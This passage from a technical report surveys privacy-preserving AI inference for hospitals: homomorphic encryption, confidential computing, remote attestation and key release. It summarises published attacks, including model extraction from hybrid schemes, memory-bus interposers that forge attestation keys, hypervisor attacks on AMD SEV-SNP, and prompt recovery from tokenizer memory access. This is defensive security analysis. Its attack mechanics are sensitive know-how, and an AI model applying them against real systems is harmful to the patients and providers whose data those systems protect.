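Basic secret sharing does not protect the answer from tampering either. If the correct result is 15, a server that adds 1 to its share changes the result to 16. Some protocols detect this, but they require more computation and communication.

Both techniques also leave a clinic free to try to copy the model through ordinary queries. The clinic can learn much more if the protocol makes it part of the computation, for instance by having it replace one of the two servers. That arrangement removes the worry about collusion, since the clinic has no reason to conspire against itself.

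### What a curious clinic learns about the model

Hybrid inference, a popular approach, gives the clinic part of the work. The server computes the linear layers (the weighted sums) on ciphertexts and sends each result to the clinic. The clinic decrypts it, applies the nonlinear function, encrypts the output and sends it back for the next layer. The server no longer needs computationally intensive polynomial approximations or bootstrapping, but the clinic sees the output of every layer.

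Without further protection, this reveals the model to the clinic. Each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of its d inputs plus a constant. If the clinic sends all zeros, it gets back the constants. If it then sends a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, it gets each constant plus the weight on the first input, and can subtract the constant to find the weight. By repeating this for the other inputs, it learns the whole layer in d + 1 queries. The server cannot detect these unusual inputs because they are encrypted.

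Recent hybrid schemes therefore shuffle the outputs of each layer and add noise to them. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that this doesn't work. The noise has to be small for the model to give correct answers, and d + 1 queries are then still enough to recover an exact summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of its outputs. If a layer's weights on one input are 3 and 2, a clinic might learn both values but not which output each belongs to.

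Kim and Lee tested the attack on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, protected in the style of the SAFHIRE scheme. They recovered this information for all the linear layers without error, using 5,712 queries in total. They also confirmed the result layer by layer on much larger image models, including ViT-B/16. Each diagnosis in a hybrid scheme already queries every layer, so a dishonest clinic might be able to spread the attack over hundreds of diagnoses that look normal.

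Knowing a layer only up to ordering does not give an attacker a working copy, but it is enough to identify the model or tell whether someone built it from another one. Kim and Lee found that this knowledge also makes other copying attacks more effective. They also found that suppressing the leaked information ruins the model's answers, which suggests that adding more noise of the same kind will not fix these schemes.

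A fully homomorphic scheme, in which the server computes all the layers itself, shows the clinic only the final output. Even that can contain more than the answer. In the toy example the clinic knows that it encrypted 2 with an error of 3, and 5 with an error of −2. It gets back 701, meaning an answer of 7 with an error of 1. If the server used secret weights w and z, the clinic has two equations:

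2w + 5z = 7 and 3w − 2z = 1

The solution is w = z = 1, so a single reply reveals both weights. To prevent this, the server must add enough noise of its own to hide the error before sending the result. A scheme designed only to keep the server from reading scans may omit this step.

### What it costs to run a language model

Until a few years ago, researchers surveying the field concluded that homomorphic encryption could not feasibly compute the nonlinear parts of modern models. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 20 systems based on the CKKS encryption scheme that have since run language models on encrypted input. The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and leading AI companies now sell much larger ones.

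Park and colleagues report some of the best speeds and compare them with those of earlier systems, including NEXUS, MOAI and one by Jayashankar and colleagues. NVIDIA makes all the graphics processors below. The RTX 4090 is a consumer card, and the others are for data centres.

| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s to process the input, then 33 s per output token |
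| Park and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 s, then 34 s per output token |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 295 s to process the input |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 128 tokens | 134 s to process the input |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 8 tokens | 225 s to process the input |
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 4 A100 | 8 tokens | 52 s per input token, averaged over a batch |

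At 33 seconds per token, an answer of 100 tokens would take nearly an hour. The 33-second figure is an estimate. Park and colleagues timed one of the model's 32 layers and multiplied by 32, and they left out the step that chooses each output token from the model's probabilities. Doubling the number of cards from four to eight shortened the time per output token by only 13 percent.

Park and colleagues leave the first 3,968 tokens of the input unencrypted. They have in mind a user who writes a long, harmless set of instructions and puts the sensitive details at the end. A clinic could do that with a standard form followed by a short description of the patient, but not with a long medical history. Only 20 percent of the implementations that Al Badawi and colleagues surveyed meet their stricter standard, which requires an unmodified model and a fully encrypted prompt.

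Averages over a batch also need careful interpretation, because NEXUS and MOAI become more efficient by packing several queries into one ciphertext. Lim and colleagues point out that this requires either one user with many queries or several users who share a key. Clinics that share a key can decrypt each other's scans, so this speedup requires them to trust one another.

Al Badawi and colleagues put the overall slowdown at about 10,000 times, and conclude that the technique remains impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting for the answer. All four work at or are affiliated with Duality Technologies, which sells privacy technology, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. Their figure agrees with the 33 seconds reported by Park and colleagues, since dividing that by 10,000 gives about 3 milliseconds, a plausible time per token for an unencrypted model of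 this size on such hardware. Lim and colleagues add that nobody has yet combined all the parts of private text generation in one system, which would need both an encrypted store of the model's earlier calculations and encrypted token selection. Andreoletti and colleagues likewise see homomorphic encryption as a long-term goal, and trusted execution environments as the option for large-scale use today.

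Computing on encrypted data is more practical for the hospitals than for a chatbot company, because their model needs only one pass to produce a diagnosis and a clinic can wait a few minutes for it. BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text, gives a rough idea of the running time. For one encrypted run, Lim and colleagues list 602 seconds with the Thor system, 344 seconds with Powerformer, which requires retraining the model, and 101 seconds with Tricycle, which Lim developed. An image model of similar size may be faster or slower, depending on its design.

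### Does the November 2026 lattice attack affect these schemes?

Learning with errors is a lattice problem, so Anthropic's papers of 30 November 2026 on lattice cryptography bear directly on homomorphic encryption. The toy scheme uses a small instance of the unstructured problem. CKKS uses a structured version, Ring-LWE, which replaces long lists of unrelated numbers with polynomials that follow a regular pattern. The pattern makes the scheme fast, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit.

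The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. These include some versions of Ring-LWE, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The panel also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder concluded that the algorithm affects the efficient homomorphic encryption schemes, CKKS and its relative BFV, but not the much less efficient GSW when it uses plain learning with errors.

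The affected schemes are not broken. Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack needs a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the CKKS survey, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

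These reassurances mostly concern the US post-quantum standards, which use polynomials of much lower degree than CKKS does. The review group is concerned about how the attack scales, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (2026). If the degree of the standards' polynomials were increased, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The standards fix the degree at 256, while Park and colleagues use 65,536 for CKKS. The new method gains on older ones as the degree rises, but CKKS also uses much larger numbers than the standards do, so only a separate calculation could show how much security it loses. The group expects others to improve the attack soon.

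Craig Gentry's original fully homomorphic scheme of 2009, used with the now-standard type of polynomial, is vulnerable to an efficient quantum attack, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2026). That attack does not carry over to today's schemes, which rest on a different problem. Anthropic, as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, and more in unstructured ones.

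The review group recommends hybrid encryption, which combines two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. This is fairly easy for a TLS connection but much harder for homomorphic encryption, because most practical alternatives to CKKS are also built on structured lattices. Buterin therefore wants researchers to find other foundations "at least as a backup". Secret sharing between servers does not depend on lattices, although some multi-party protocols use homomorphic encryption to prepare their random numbers.

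If a clinic sends its homomorphic ciphertexts over TLS, a network eavesdropper would have to break both layers of encryption. The cloud operator receives the ciphertexts without the TLS layer and could store them for decades. For a child's scan, the clinic is therefore relying on Ring-LWE to remain unbroken for the patient's lifetime, or on the operator to delete the ciphertexts.

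## Which adversaries is confidential computing designed to keep out?

Confidential computing lets the server decrypt a clinic's scan, but only inside a part of the machine that the cloud operator's software cannot read. The model then runs on unencrypted data, which avoids the heavy slowdown of homomorphic encryption.

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly to stop software attacks by other customers on the same server and by the operator's administrators. It is not designed to stop most physical attacks, and it cannot protect anyone from the chip makers.

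### Keeping the operator's software out of memory

A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a hypervisor, the program that creates them and divides the hardware among them. Normally the hypervisor can read all their memory. AMD (2020) describes how its SEV-SNP technology prevents this. The processor generates a random key for each protected virtual machine and keeps it where no software can read it directly. The processor uses this key to encrypt data on the way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. An administrator who copies the memory while the model is processing a scan gets only ciphertext.

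Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Suppose the hospitals' program keeps a list of clinics with valid accounts. A hostile hypervisor could copy the encrypted memory page that holds the list, wait until the hospitals remove a clinic, and then put the old copy back. This would restore the clinic's access even though the hypervisor cannot read the page. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page. The processor checks the table before every write and blocks software that does not own the page. When a protected machine reads one of its private pages, it therefore gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

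AMD's earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, lack this table. AMD designed them for a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not hostile, so customers who distrust the operator need to check which version they are renting.

A protected machine communicates with the outside world through shared memory pages that the operator can read, so its software has to encrypt any sensitive data before putting it there, for example with TLS.

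### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects only the part of a program that runs inside an enclave. Developers split the program and put only the sensitive part in the enclave, which keeps the trusted computing base (all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection) small. But splitting a program is difficult, and ANSSI notes that many customers instead use frameworks that run a whole application inside the enclave, which loses the benefit of a small trusted computing base.

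Confidential virtual machines, such as those based on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, protect an entire virtual machine. The hospitals could move their program into one without rewriting it, but they would also have to trust the operating system inside it.

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a secret key. The virtual machine then encrypts the scan and places it in a shared memory page, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it internally. Someone who records the traffic between the two sees only ciphertext.

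The scan is in plaintext inside the GPU's own memory. That memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and would probably destroy the chip. Connections between GPUs are more exposed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPUs in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems exchange data unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic too.

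NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises near-native performance for its latest systems. Their security is harder for outsiders to judge because NVIDIA publishes little about the design. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design by intercepting messages between the software and the GPU and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

### Checking what runs on a distant machine

Memory encryption does not protect the data if the operator starts a different program or runs the right program on an unprotected server. Remote attestation lets the hospitals check for both.

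When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its initial contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. This hash is called the measurement. The processor puts it in a report with its own model, firmware version and security settings, and signs the report with a key stored in the hardware. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor. The hospitals check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash of the program they built.

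A matching report shows which code started on which kind of chip, but not whether that code is safe. A program that sends every scan to a stranger could produce a valid report. The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so code loaded later goes unchecked unless each piece of software checks the next before running it.

The operator can read the program before it starts, so the hospitals cannot hide a decryption key inside it. They have to send the key after the program starts, once they have checked the report.

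### Releasing the key

Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft guide from NIST, demonstrate this with an encrypted model that assesses diabetes risk. The model runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Azure, Microsoft's cloud:

1. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public key in its attestation evidence.
2. It sends the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks it and returns a token.
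3. It forwards the token to a key broker, which compares the token's contents with a key-release policy.
4. If they match, the broker fetches the model's decryption key from a key management system and encrypts it so that only the program's private key can unlock it.
5. The program decrypts the model and runs it on sample patient data. For a 37-year-old with a body mass index of 36.5, the answer is "high-risk".
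6. The program clears the decrypted model from memory.

The key pair from the first step prevents a simple theft. An administrator who copies the token and presents it to the broker gets back an encrypted key that only the original program can decrypt.

Protection then depends on the policy in the third step, and the draft's sample policy is weak. According to the text, the broker releases the key only if the machine's trusted computing base is up to date, but the sample policy sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to false. Its only other condition is that the evidence comes from Intel TDX. It specifies no measurement, so an attacker's own program, running in another TDX machine, could also satisfy it. Bartock and colleagues say elsewhere that a policy may require an approved version of the model and current firmware. Hospitals that copied the sample without adding these checks would have working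 encryption and attestation, but little protection against an attacker who can reach the key broker.

### Which attackers the chip makers include

ANSSI sorts the possible attackers into four classes. The chip makers' own documents cover them unevenly:

| Attacker | Example | Do the chip makers promise protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Another customer on the same server | Yes, except against many side channels |
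| Malicious administrator | An employee of the operator who controls the hypervisor | Yes, except against many side channels and denial of service |
| Physical attacker | A technician who attaches a probe | Only against some simpler attacks |
| Manufacturer or its supply chain | Someone with a copy of the keys inside the chip | No |

ANSSI expects ordinary virtual machines to protect customers adequately from other tenants, and recommends confidential ones as an extra layer. Customers need confidential computing mainly for protection from cloud administrators. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) assumes that the cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor, install malicious devices or alter a customer's program before launch. Intel's stated goal for TDX is protection "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders" (Valamehr, 2026, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*).

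An insider may also have physical access to the servers. AMD promises protection against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but not against someone who attacks the wiring between processor and memory while the machine is running. In 2025 researchers attacked that wiring on current servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD replied that it planned no fix because such attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) likewise said the work did not change its position.

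NVIDIA's documents are less consistent about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including probes on the connection to the GPU and on the server's main memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks as out of scope, without exception. Protection of main memory depends on the Intel or AMD processor, so the hospitals should rely on what those companies promise.

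These exclusions matter because a cloud operator has physical access to its machines. The chip makers promise to stop the operator from reading a scan through the hypervisor, but not from sending a technician to attach a probe. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud operator to choose a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware in a secure building. ANSSI does not consider the technology strong enough even against an administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, because researchers have repeatedly broken the protections over the past decade.

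Side channels are the other large exclusion. Suppose the hospitals' program uses one page of memory to prepare a "malignant" report and another for a "benign" one. The hypervisor cannot read either page, but it may be able to detect which one the program used. AMD's 2020 threat model leaves software developers to prevent this kind of leak, which they can do by writing the program to use the same pages whatever the diagnosis. *SNPeek*, AMD's response to a research toolkit of the same name, classifies the toolkit's side-channel attacks as known and out of scope.

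AMD has since added some protections. Its recent Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which removes one source of clues about the encrypted data. For the newer EPYC 9006 generation, AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" but doesn't name specific attacks. StorageReview reports that these chips will also come with a manufacturing history that customers can verify. This could help expose supply-chain tampering, though customers would still have to trust AMD's records.

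### Attacks that leave the hardware intact

NVIDIA also excludes several ways to lose data that do not require breaking the hardware:

- **Vulnerable or malicious code.** If the hospitals' program has a flaw that lets a clinic run its own commands, the attacker can read the data just as the program can.
- **Logging.** The hardware does not protect scans that the program itself writes to an ordinary log.
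- **A compromised key-release administrator.** Someone who controls the policy can approve a program of their own and wait for the key to arrive.

The last exclusion is denial of service, since the operator still controls the machines.

### Trusting the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer's signature. An attacker with a copy of the signing key from one genuine processor could use an ordinary computer to sign a false report that the hospitals' approved program is running in a protected machine. The report would have a valid signature and the expected measurement, so the key broker would release the model's key. If the attacker also had a copy of the encrypted weights from the operator's storage, they could then decrypt the model.

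To steal scans, the attacker must also direct the clinics to the false server, which the cloud operator is well placed to do. A manufacturer acting alone might therefore get no scans, but a manufacturer and an operator working together, or a state that can compel both, could read them all.

A manufacturer could also sign altered firmware that weakens the protection. The attestation report would show the new version number, but customers would have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what that version does.

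A European hospital that chooses a European cloud operator to avoid the US CLOUD Act still depends on chip makers under US jurisdiction, because AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. The risk is different, though, because a chip maker does not normally hold its customers' scans and so has none to hand over. Forcing it to forge attestation reports or weaken firmware would require a different and much more drastic kind of order.

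Customers have limited independent assurance that confidential computing platforms are secure. In October 2025, ANSSI said that none of the main platforms had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the international scheme for certifying security products. Customers had to rely on the manufacturers' documentation and on whatever flaws researchers found. Using a GPU means trusting a second manufacturer. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during production. A failure by the maker of the main processor would expose the data before it reached the GPU, and a failure by NVIDIA would expose it afterwards.

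### How the operator can get back in

In principle, the hospitals have to trust only the chip makers and their own program, but the operator often supplies part of the software inside the protected machine, including the firmware that starts it. The operator may also supply a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. The NIST demonstration gets its attestation evidence through a virtual TPM on Azure.

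If the hospitals cannot inspect this software, a dishonest operator could use it to insert its own code. In its 2025 paper, ANSSI found that no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines let customers check the whole chain. Some operators ran the virtual TPM outside the protected machine, next to the hypervisor. Customers who rent an entire physical server can supply their own firmware, but this takes considerable expertise.

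The operator can get in more easily through key management. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares three places to keep the key that decrypts a model.

The most convenient option is the operator's own key service, which may already support attestation. As with BYOK, though, the operator could still use the key, and so could someone who steals the password of the hospitals' cloud administrator. The thief would find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy and ask the service to decrypt them, without attacking the protected machine.

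The hospitals could instead run a key server on their own premises. They would then have to secure it and write software to check attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. ANSSI adds that a failure at either site or in the link between them would stop the service.

The third option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it leave. This is difficult to build because some environments have no permanent storage, so a restart could erase the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND calls for this arrangement for AI models that would be especially dangerous if stolen. RAND also wants the environment to resist physical attacks, which goes beyond what AMD and Intel have promised.

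### Who gets to check the report

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate two assets, the model's weights and the users' data. A system can protect either one without the other.

The hospitals protect the weights by releasing the key only to a program they have attested. This does not protect the clinics' scans if they first arrive at an ordinary web server, which decrypts them and passes them on. So each clinic's computer has to check the attestation report itself and encrypt the scan with a public key from the report, which ensures that only the protected program can read it.

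The clinics also need to know what code the measurement represents. If the hospitals alone write and build the program, they could add a line that saves every scan, and the report would still correctly confirm that this program is running. The paper recommends letting all parties inspect the source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program, so a clinic or its auditor can confirm that the published code matches the measurement. The hospitals can share the code without revealing the weights, because the program loads the weights only after it starts.

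ANSSI similarly distinguishes customers who attest their own program from those who buy a "confidential service". The hospitals belong to the first group if they rent a confidential virtual machine, choose its code and decide when to release the key. With a confidential service, a provider runs its own database, key service or AI model in protected hardware for many customers. The provider chooses the code and can change it.

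ANSSI says customers can never meaningfully attest such a service and should treat it with the same caution as the ordinary version. This may be too strong if the provider publishes its code and lets each user's device check the attestation report, as Apple and Meta have tried to do with some of their AI services. But a clinic that cannot make these checks has to trust the hospitals with its scans, however well the hospitals have protected their model from the cloud operator.

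## How well does confidential computing withstand a hostile operator?

Confidential computing stops a cloud operator from casually reading a customer's memory, but it does not reliably stop an operator that deliberately attacks a particular customer. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers read protected memory, forged attestation reports and recovered chatbot prompts on current Intel and AMD servers. Some of these attacks require brief access to the machine and less than $200 in parts, while others require only control of the hypervisor, which every operator has.

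### What server memory encryption leaves out

Current servers encrypt memory deterministically. For a given key, the ciphertext depends only on the data and its address:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

A program that writes the same value to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext twice. Suppose the hospitals' program always stores its latest diagnosis in the same place. Someone who records the traffic between processor and memory cannot decrypt it, but can tell which patients had the same diagnosis. If they also pose as a clinic and send in a scan of a tumour known to be malignant, they learn which ciphertext means "malignant".

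The encryption also lacks freshness, the assurance that the processor gets back the latest value written to an address. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back in its original place, it still decrypts correctly. The ownership table in AMD's SEV-SNP stops a hypervisor from restoring an old page, but it controls only what software writes, so it has no effect on a circuit board attached to the wiring.

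Chip makers accepted these weaknesses to protect more memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Even a fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, has about 16 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each, which is too much for the older version to hold.

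### Listening to the memory wiring

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out an attack called WireTap using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server. They recorded encrypted memory traffic and built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their likely contents, which let them attack the keys that sign SGX attestation reports. WireTap worked on third-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, puts the cost at about $1,000.

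In October 2025 the same group published TEE.fail, which extends the attack to the DDR5 memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They tested it on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a hostile operator has.

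Their main target was the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. Each signature uses a secret one-time number k. To compute the signature, the software repeatedly fetches values from a table, and each fetch depends on a few bits of k. The researchers saw the encrypted table when the software filled it, and then saw which of those ciphertexts it fetched. That gave them k. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, r and s, so they could calculate the signing key d:

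d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. One signature was enough.

The key came from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could sign a report for any program on any computer, even one without protected hardware. An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key, and use the key to impersonate a protected machine elsewhere. A key-release policy that demands current firmware would not help the hospitals, because the attacker fills in every field of the report, including the firmware version.

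The same forgery undermines NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation report from a GPU in one computer and presented it as if it came from another. They then ran a language-model application with no protection, and it still passed the attestation checks.

Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone who taps the wiring. On one of these chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The attack worked even though the OpenSSL code was "constant-time", meaning written to avoid leaking secrets through timing.

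AMD and Intel both consider the attack out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can change how these chips encrypt memory.

### Making the processor read old data

An active interposer interferes with memory traffic. Battering RAM, published in 2025 by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing less than $50 to make two addresses point to the same memory cell, so that an attacker could copy old ciphertext back into place. This gave the attacker access to everything in an SGX enclave on Intel servers and let them falsify SEV-SNP attestation on AMD servers.

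Battering RAM works only on DDR4. Intel again called the attack out of scope, but recommended an optional setting, cryptographic integrity mode, for additional protection on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. In this mode the processor stores a short authentication code with each block of memory and checks the code when it reads the block. A valid code shows that the block was written with the right key, but not that it is the latest version.

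De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploited that difference in *DDRop* (September 2026). Their interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Its parts cost $159, excluding labour and development, and the team has published the designs. The interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without alerting the processor, which then reads the old contents as if they were new. After one visit to the machine, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

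On Intel TDX, the attacker targets page tables, which determine what physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears the space for a new page table by writing empty entries. If the attacker makes those writes disappear, data they left there earlier becomes the page table. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server, including other customers' memory.

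De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plaintext. The attacker cannot choose the exact value of the debug setting, because the victim's key scrambles whatever the attacker writes, but each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. Afterwards the attacker restores the original data, and the victim's attestation reports look the same as before.

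They also altered the measurement of a virtual machine that they controlled, so that it passed attestation as someone else's approved program. Cryptographic integrity mode prevents only some of this:

| Result on Intel TDX | Default mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's protected memory | Yes | No |
| Switch another customer's machine into debug mode | Yes | No |
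| Make the attacker's own machine pass as an approved one | Yes | Yes |

The last result matters for the hospitals even if nobody can access their running program, because the key broker would release the model's key to the rogue machine.

The team showed that DDRop can interfere with protected machines on AMD servers, but forged attestation only on Intel. The researchers informed both companies before publication. Both companies had declared interposer attacks out of scope the year before.

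### Attacks through the operator's own software

Attacks that need no hardware tampering are a more serious failure, because the chip makers do promise to stop a malicious hypervisor. In November 2026, researchers disclosed two such attacks on AMD SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall.

Mior, an attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich, targets the ownership table while a security processor on the chip is filling it in during server startup. The team redirected the processor's writes to a graphics card under the team's control, which left part of the real table empty, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then change the protections at will. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine and could read and change its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In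 another test, the team made a malicious virtual machine present the measurement of a harmless one.

*Mior* (2026), XCA's own account of the attack, describes it as software-only, but the attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), and the machine needs an add-in device such as a graphics card. An operator has all of these, but an administrator who manages virtual machines may not be allowed to change the BIOS. XCA tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and considers the Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations potentially affected.

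Skyfall, an attack developed at ETH Zurich and Google, requires control of only the hypervisor. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves part of the machine's saved state in its cache. The hypervisor can then read that data through Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of timing flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. *SKYFALL* attributes part of the problem to gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for those flaws.

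The team recovered a disk-encryption key and the contents of a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on. With such a key, the operator could decrypt the hospitals' stored training records. However, the researchers altered the victim's operating system to pause while the key was in a register, which made the key easier to capture. A real attacker would have to step through the program until the key appeared. The researchers say an existing tool can do this, but their demonstration is less complete than Mior's.

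AMD treats both as flaws to fix:

| Attack | AMD's first fix | Platform firmware for server makers |
|---|---|---|
| Mior | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026 | Planned for December 2026 |
| Skyfall | Microcode dated 12 August 2026 | Planned for November 2026 |

The server's manufacturer supplies the BIOS update, but in a cloud the operator has to install it, and a hostile operator could choose not to. The hospitals should therefore release keys only to machines whose attestation reports show the patched firmware version. Mior, as demonstrated, changes the measurement in a report but not the firmware version, so this check should still work. A policy that turns off the check for current firmware, as the sample in NIST's draft guide does, would accept an unpatched server.

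Mior is also the latest in a series of attacks. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier one by some of the same researchers, Fabricked, corrupted the same table and succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces Fabricked to a missing check in the security processor's firmware. Mior exploits a separate flaw. A third attack, RMPocalypse, corrupted the table in 2025. Intel's firmware has had problems too. Google's review of TDX 1.5 cites a joint review by Microsoft and Intel that found several vulnerabilities. Each patch fixes a real flaw, but customers have little reason to assume that no more will be found.

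### Recovering prompts from memory access patterns

Even a fully patched hypervisor can observe which parts of memory a protected program uses, and for language models that can be enough to reveal the prompt.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks up each token's number in a large table. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues showed in *TDXRay* that a hypervisor on an Intel TDX server can follow these lookups. The hypervisor temporarily blocks access to pages of the table, which Intel allows so that operators can move virtual machines. When the tokenizer needs a blocked page, the hardware notifies the hypervisor.

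For the model Llama 3.2, the table has 128,256 entries on 2,175 pages, so knowing the page narrows each lookup to about 59 candidates. The hypervisor then checks which 64-byte section of the page is in the processor's cache. This usually leaves one or two candidates, and the order of the lookups helps to resolve any remaining ambiguity.

The operator first has to find where each part of the table sits in memory by sending the service thousands of specially chosen prompts, so it must be able to use the service as a customer could. This mapping took about six hours and stays valid until the service restarts. Once the mapping is done, each victim's prompt leaks the first time the tokenizer processes it.

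The researchers tested 500 one-sentence questions, and separately 500 invented personal profiles with card details and US Social Security numbers:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with full card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

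Similarity here is one minus the error rate, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the text divided by the length of the longer version. During the attack, the tokenizer averaged 62 milliseconds per question for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

The team found the underlying leak on all three generations of Xeon it examined, and ran the prompt recovery on the newest. Both models were small, and the virtual machine had a single processor core. Prompts would probably be harder to recover from a busy service that handles many at once. Hornetz and colleagues argue that protecting the GPU would not help, because tokenizers normally run on the main processor. They didn't test a GPU system, but the attack doesn't depend on where the model runs.

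In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the leak. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent it in the software inside the protected machine. AMD, in its own *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its processors, and likewise advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

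This advice is practical for tokenizers. Hornetz and colleagues tried a lookup table whose access patterns look the same for every word. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, but that was still only microseconds per token, far less than the model takes. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. However, the provider of the AI service has to build in such a defence, and users can confirm that it has only if they or an auditor can inspect the code.

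Fixing the tokenizer does not protect the model's own computation. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models that save time by skipping inactive neurons. In many models, most neurons have no effect on a given token, so some software does not load their weights, and the weights it does load depend on the text.

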